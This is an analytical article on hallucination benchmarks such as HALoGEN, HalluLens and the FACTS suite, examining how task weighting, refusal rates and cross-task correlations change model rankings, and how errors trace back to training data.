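| Summaries | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Simplified texts | 9% | 9% | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| Biographies | 51% | 51% | 34% | 45% | 35% |
| Yes/no questions | 57% | 58% | 84% | 89% | 87% |
| Counting questions | 83% | 78% | 81% | 86% | 69% |

The pattern holds without exception only for summaries, simplified texts and biographies. The fourth task, where it fails, must be counting, since Llama-2 70B did slightly worse there than the 13B model. Biographies benefit most from larger models, which makes sense if those models retain more information about obscure people.

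They found no such trend on refusal tasks. Averaged over the three tasks, Llama-2 7B answered 44% of the prompts it should have declined, the 13B model 67% and the 70B model 54%. Bang and colleagues later tested three sizes of Llama-3.1 in HalluLens on questions about things that don't exist. The 8B model accepted the invented thing as real in 13% of cases, the 70B model in 24% and the 405B model in 7%. The later Llama-3.3 70B did so in 41%. Post-training probably affects refusals more than model size does.

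### How an average depends on its tasks

To average results over tasks, a benchmark's designers must decide which tasks to include and how much each should count. The table shows the average hallucination rates of three models in HALoGEN, recalculated in several ways.

| Average | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries and simplified texts only | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| All six answering tasks, equal weight | 29% | 34% | 35% |
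| The same without yes/no questions | 18% | 24% | 31% |
| All six, weighted by number of prompts | 33% | 37% | 34% |
| All six, every claim counted equally | 23% | 34% | 45% |

GPT-4 always comes first, but its lead over Llama-2 7B ranges from 1 to 22 points. Llama-3 70B and Llama-2 7B are almost level in the published average. Weighting by prompts puts Llama-2 7B ahead, because it did far better on the yes/no task, which has the most prompts. Pooling the claims gives Llama-3 70B a lead of more than 10 points, because biographies contain many more claims than yes/no answers.

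None of these weightings is correct in general, but publishing the scores for each task lets readers choose their own.

### HalluLens

HalluLens tests 13 models from 2024 on three main tasks. One has 5,000 short questions whose answers are in Wikipedia. Another has 250 prompts that need an answer of at least a paragraph. The third has questions about invented things, such as a species whose name combines parts of two real ones, or a bookstore that doesn't exist. Bang and colleagues also quote summarisation results from Vectara's leaderboard in December 2024.

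| Model | Summaries with a hallucination | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers, when attempted | Short questions declined | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 29% | 45% | 4% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 3.9% | 43% | 27% | 57% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4.0% | 48% | 50% | 20% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 5.4% | 55% | 48% | 83% | 13% |

These four models rank in the same order on summaries and long answers. On questions about invented things, GPT-4o drops from first to last of the four, and to tenth of all 13. It rarely declines to answer, which helps its results on questions that have an answer but hurts them here. Llama-3.1 8B declines most questions about both real and invented things, so its low hallucination rate on invented things is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

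Across all 13 models, the share of short questions a model answers correctly has almost no rank correlation (0.05) with how well it rejects invented things. The share of its attempted answers that are correct has a correlation of about 0.6 with how well it does so. A model scores higher on this second measure if it declines when it is unsure, which is much the same behavior as rejecting invented things.

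Two tasks can also rank models similarly while giving very different error rates. The test that uses invented names has one part about species and medicines and another about businesses, events and products. Bang and colleagues report a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.59 between the two parts, which means that 62 of the 78 pairs of models are in the same order in both. But GPT-4o accepted 66% of the invented names in the first part and 19% in the second.

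### The FACTS suite

More recent models show a similar divergence. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on four tasks: long answers from a supplied document, short questions from memory, short questions with a search tool, and questions about images. The FACTS Score is the plain average of the four accuracies. All the models in the table date from 2025.

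| Model | FACTS Score | Document | Memory | Search | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 39.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.4 | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |

o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same average, but o3 is much better at answering from memory and Claude at staying within a document. A user with either need would be badly served by the average.

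Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between the document and memory tasks is only 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7. That interval allows for a moderate relationship, but not for one as close as HALoGEN found between its two reading tasks. Differences in how often models decline to answer explain little of the low correlation. The memory task counts declining as a failure, so GPT-5 mini, which declined 68% of the questions, scored 16% even though it got half of its attempts right. But ranking the models by accuracy on attempted questions raises the correlation only to 0.34.

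The correlation between the document and search tasks is even lower, at 0.04, but it rises to 0.54 without Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came first and second on documents but 13th and 15th on search. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and some that a Gemini model could answer by searching. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the two judges on the document task. These choices could have lowered the Gemini models' search scores and raised their document scores, though the models may also be better at reading documents than at searching. Search questions chosen without using any Gemini model would help settle this.

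Results were similarly split within HalluHard, where Claude Opus 4.5 with search beat GPT-5.2 on research questions but lost to it on coding.

On the same set of questions, one model can give more correct answers than another and also more wrong ones, because it declines to answer less often. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 and Grok 4 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. These rates must be shares of the questions that a model did not get right, since 39% and 81% add up to more than 100%. GPT-5 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 49% of all the questions and Grok 4 to about 39%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered just 16% correctly, but it gave a wrong answer to only about 22%.

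Results on two tasks can correlate strongly when both tasks draw on the same knowledge. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) compared how accurately models describe Chinese people, places and other entities with how well they locate hallucinations in a text. The rank correlation was 0.74, which the paper attributes mainly to both tasks relying on the model's memory of facts.

### Where the errors come from

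If errors on different tasks have different causes, a model could easily be good at one task and bad at another. Ravichander and colleagues looked for causes by searching training text for the facts that models got wrong. They sort errors into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or a correct one that the model took out of context.
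- **Type C:** neither was there, so the model made something up by overgeneralising.

One error can be both A and B. For example, a model's training data might include both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy sites that he was born in Kenya.

Training data was available only for OLMo. For the Llama models, the search instead used C4, a public collection of web text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it used OpenWebText, another such collection.

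| Error | Evidence that counted as Type B | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | the name occurs in the text | 38% to 72% of distinct names found, depending on the model |
| Wrong college for a US senator | the senator and the wrong college occur together, and a sample of ten documents supports the link | the correct college was often present (Type A) |
| Impossible meeting | both people's names occur in one document | rare, so mostly Types A and C |

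These results suggest that the causes differ between tasks, but the tests differ too. A package name only has to appear somewhere in the searched data, while a wrong college needs a document that supports it. Some of the contrast between code and senators could therefore come from the looser rule for code. Searching a stand-in corpus also can't show that a fact was absent from the real training data, so the evidence for Type C is weaker for Llama than for OLMo.

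The real modules that the detector wrongly flagged probably inflate the share for code. For GPT-4, 13 of 25 distinct flagged names turned up, or 52%. If all four real names among the published examples were in that 13, removing them would leave 9 of 21, or 43%. The share was highest for Llama-3 70B (72%) and lowest for OLMo (38%). If Llama, the stronger model, invents fewer names, real modules will make up more of what the detector flags, so its higher share may not mean that it learned more falsehoods.

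For simplified texts, Ravichander and colleagues found 65% of the checkable hallucinated terms in training data. This is weak evidence that the training data caused the errors, because most ordinary terms appear somewhere in a large collection of web text anyway.

*OLMoTrace* (2025), a newer tracing tool, finds word-for-word matches between an OLMo model's output and its training data, and lets users open the matching documents. In one example, it traces a statement that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. Repeating HALoGEN's analysis this way would remove the need for stand-ins for the training data, but a match doesn't prove that a document caused an error. Showing causation would require training the same model with and without the document, and Ravichander and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.
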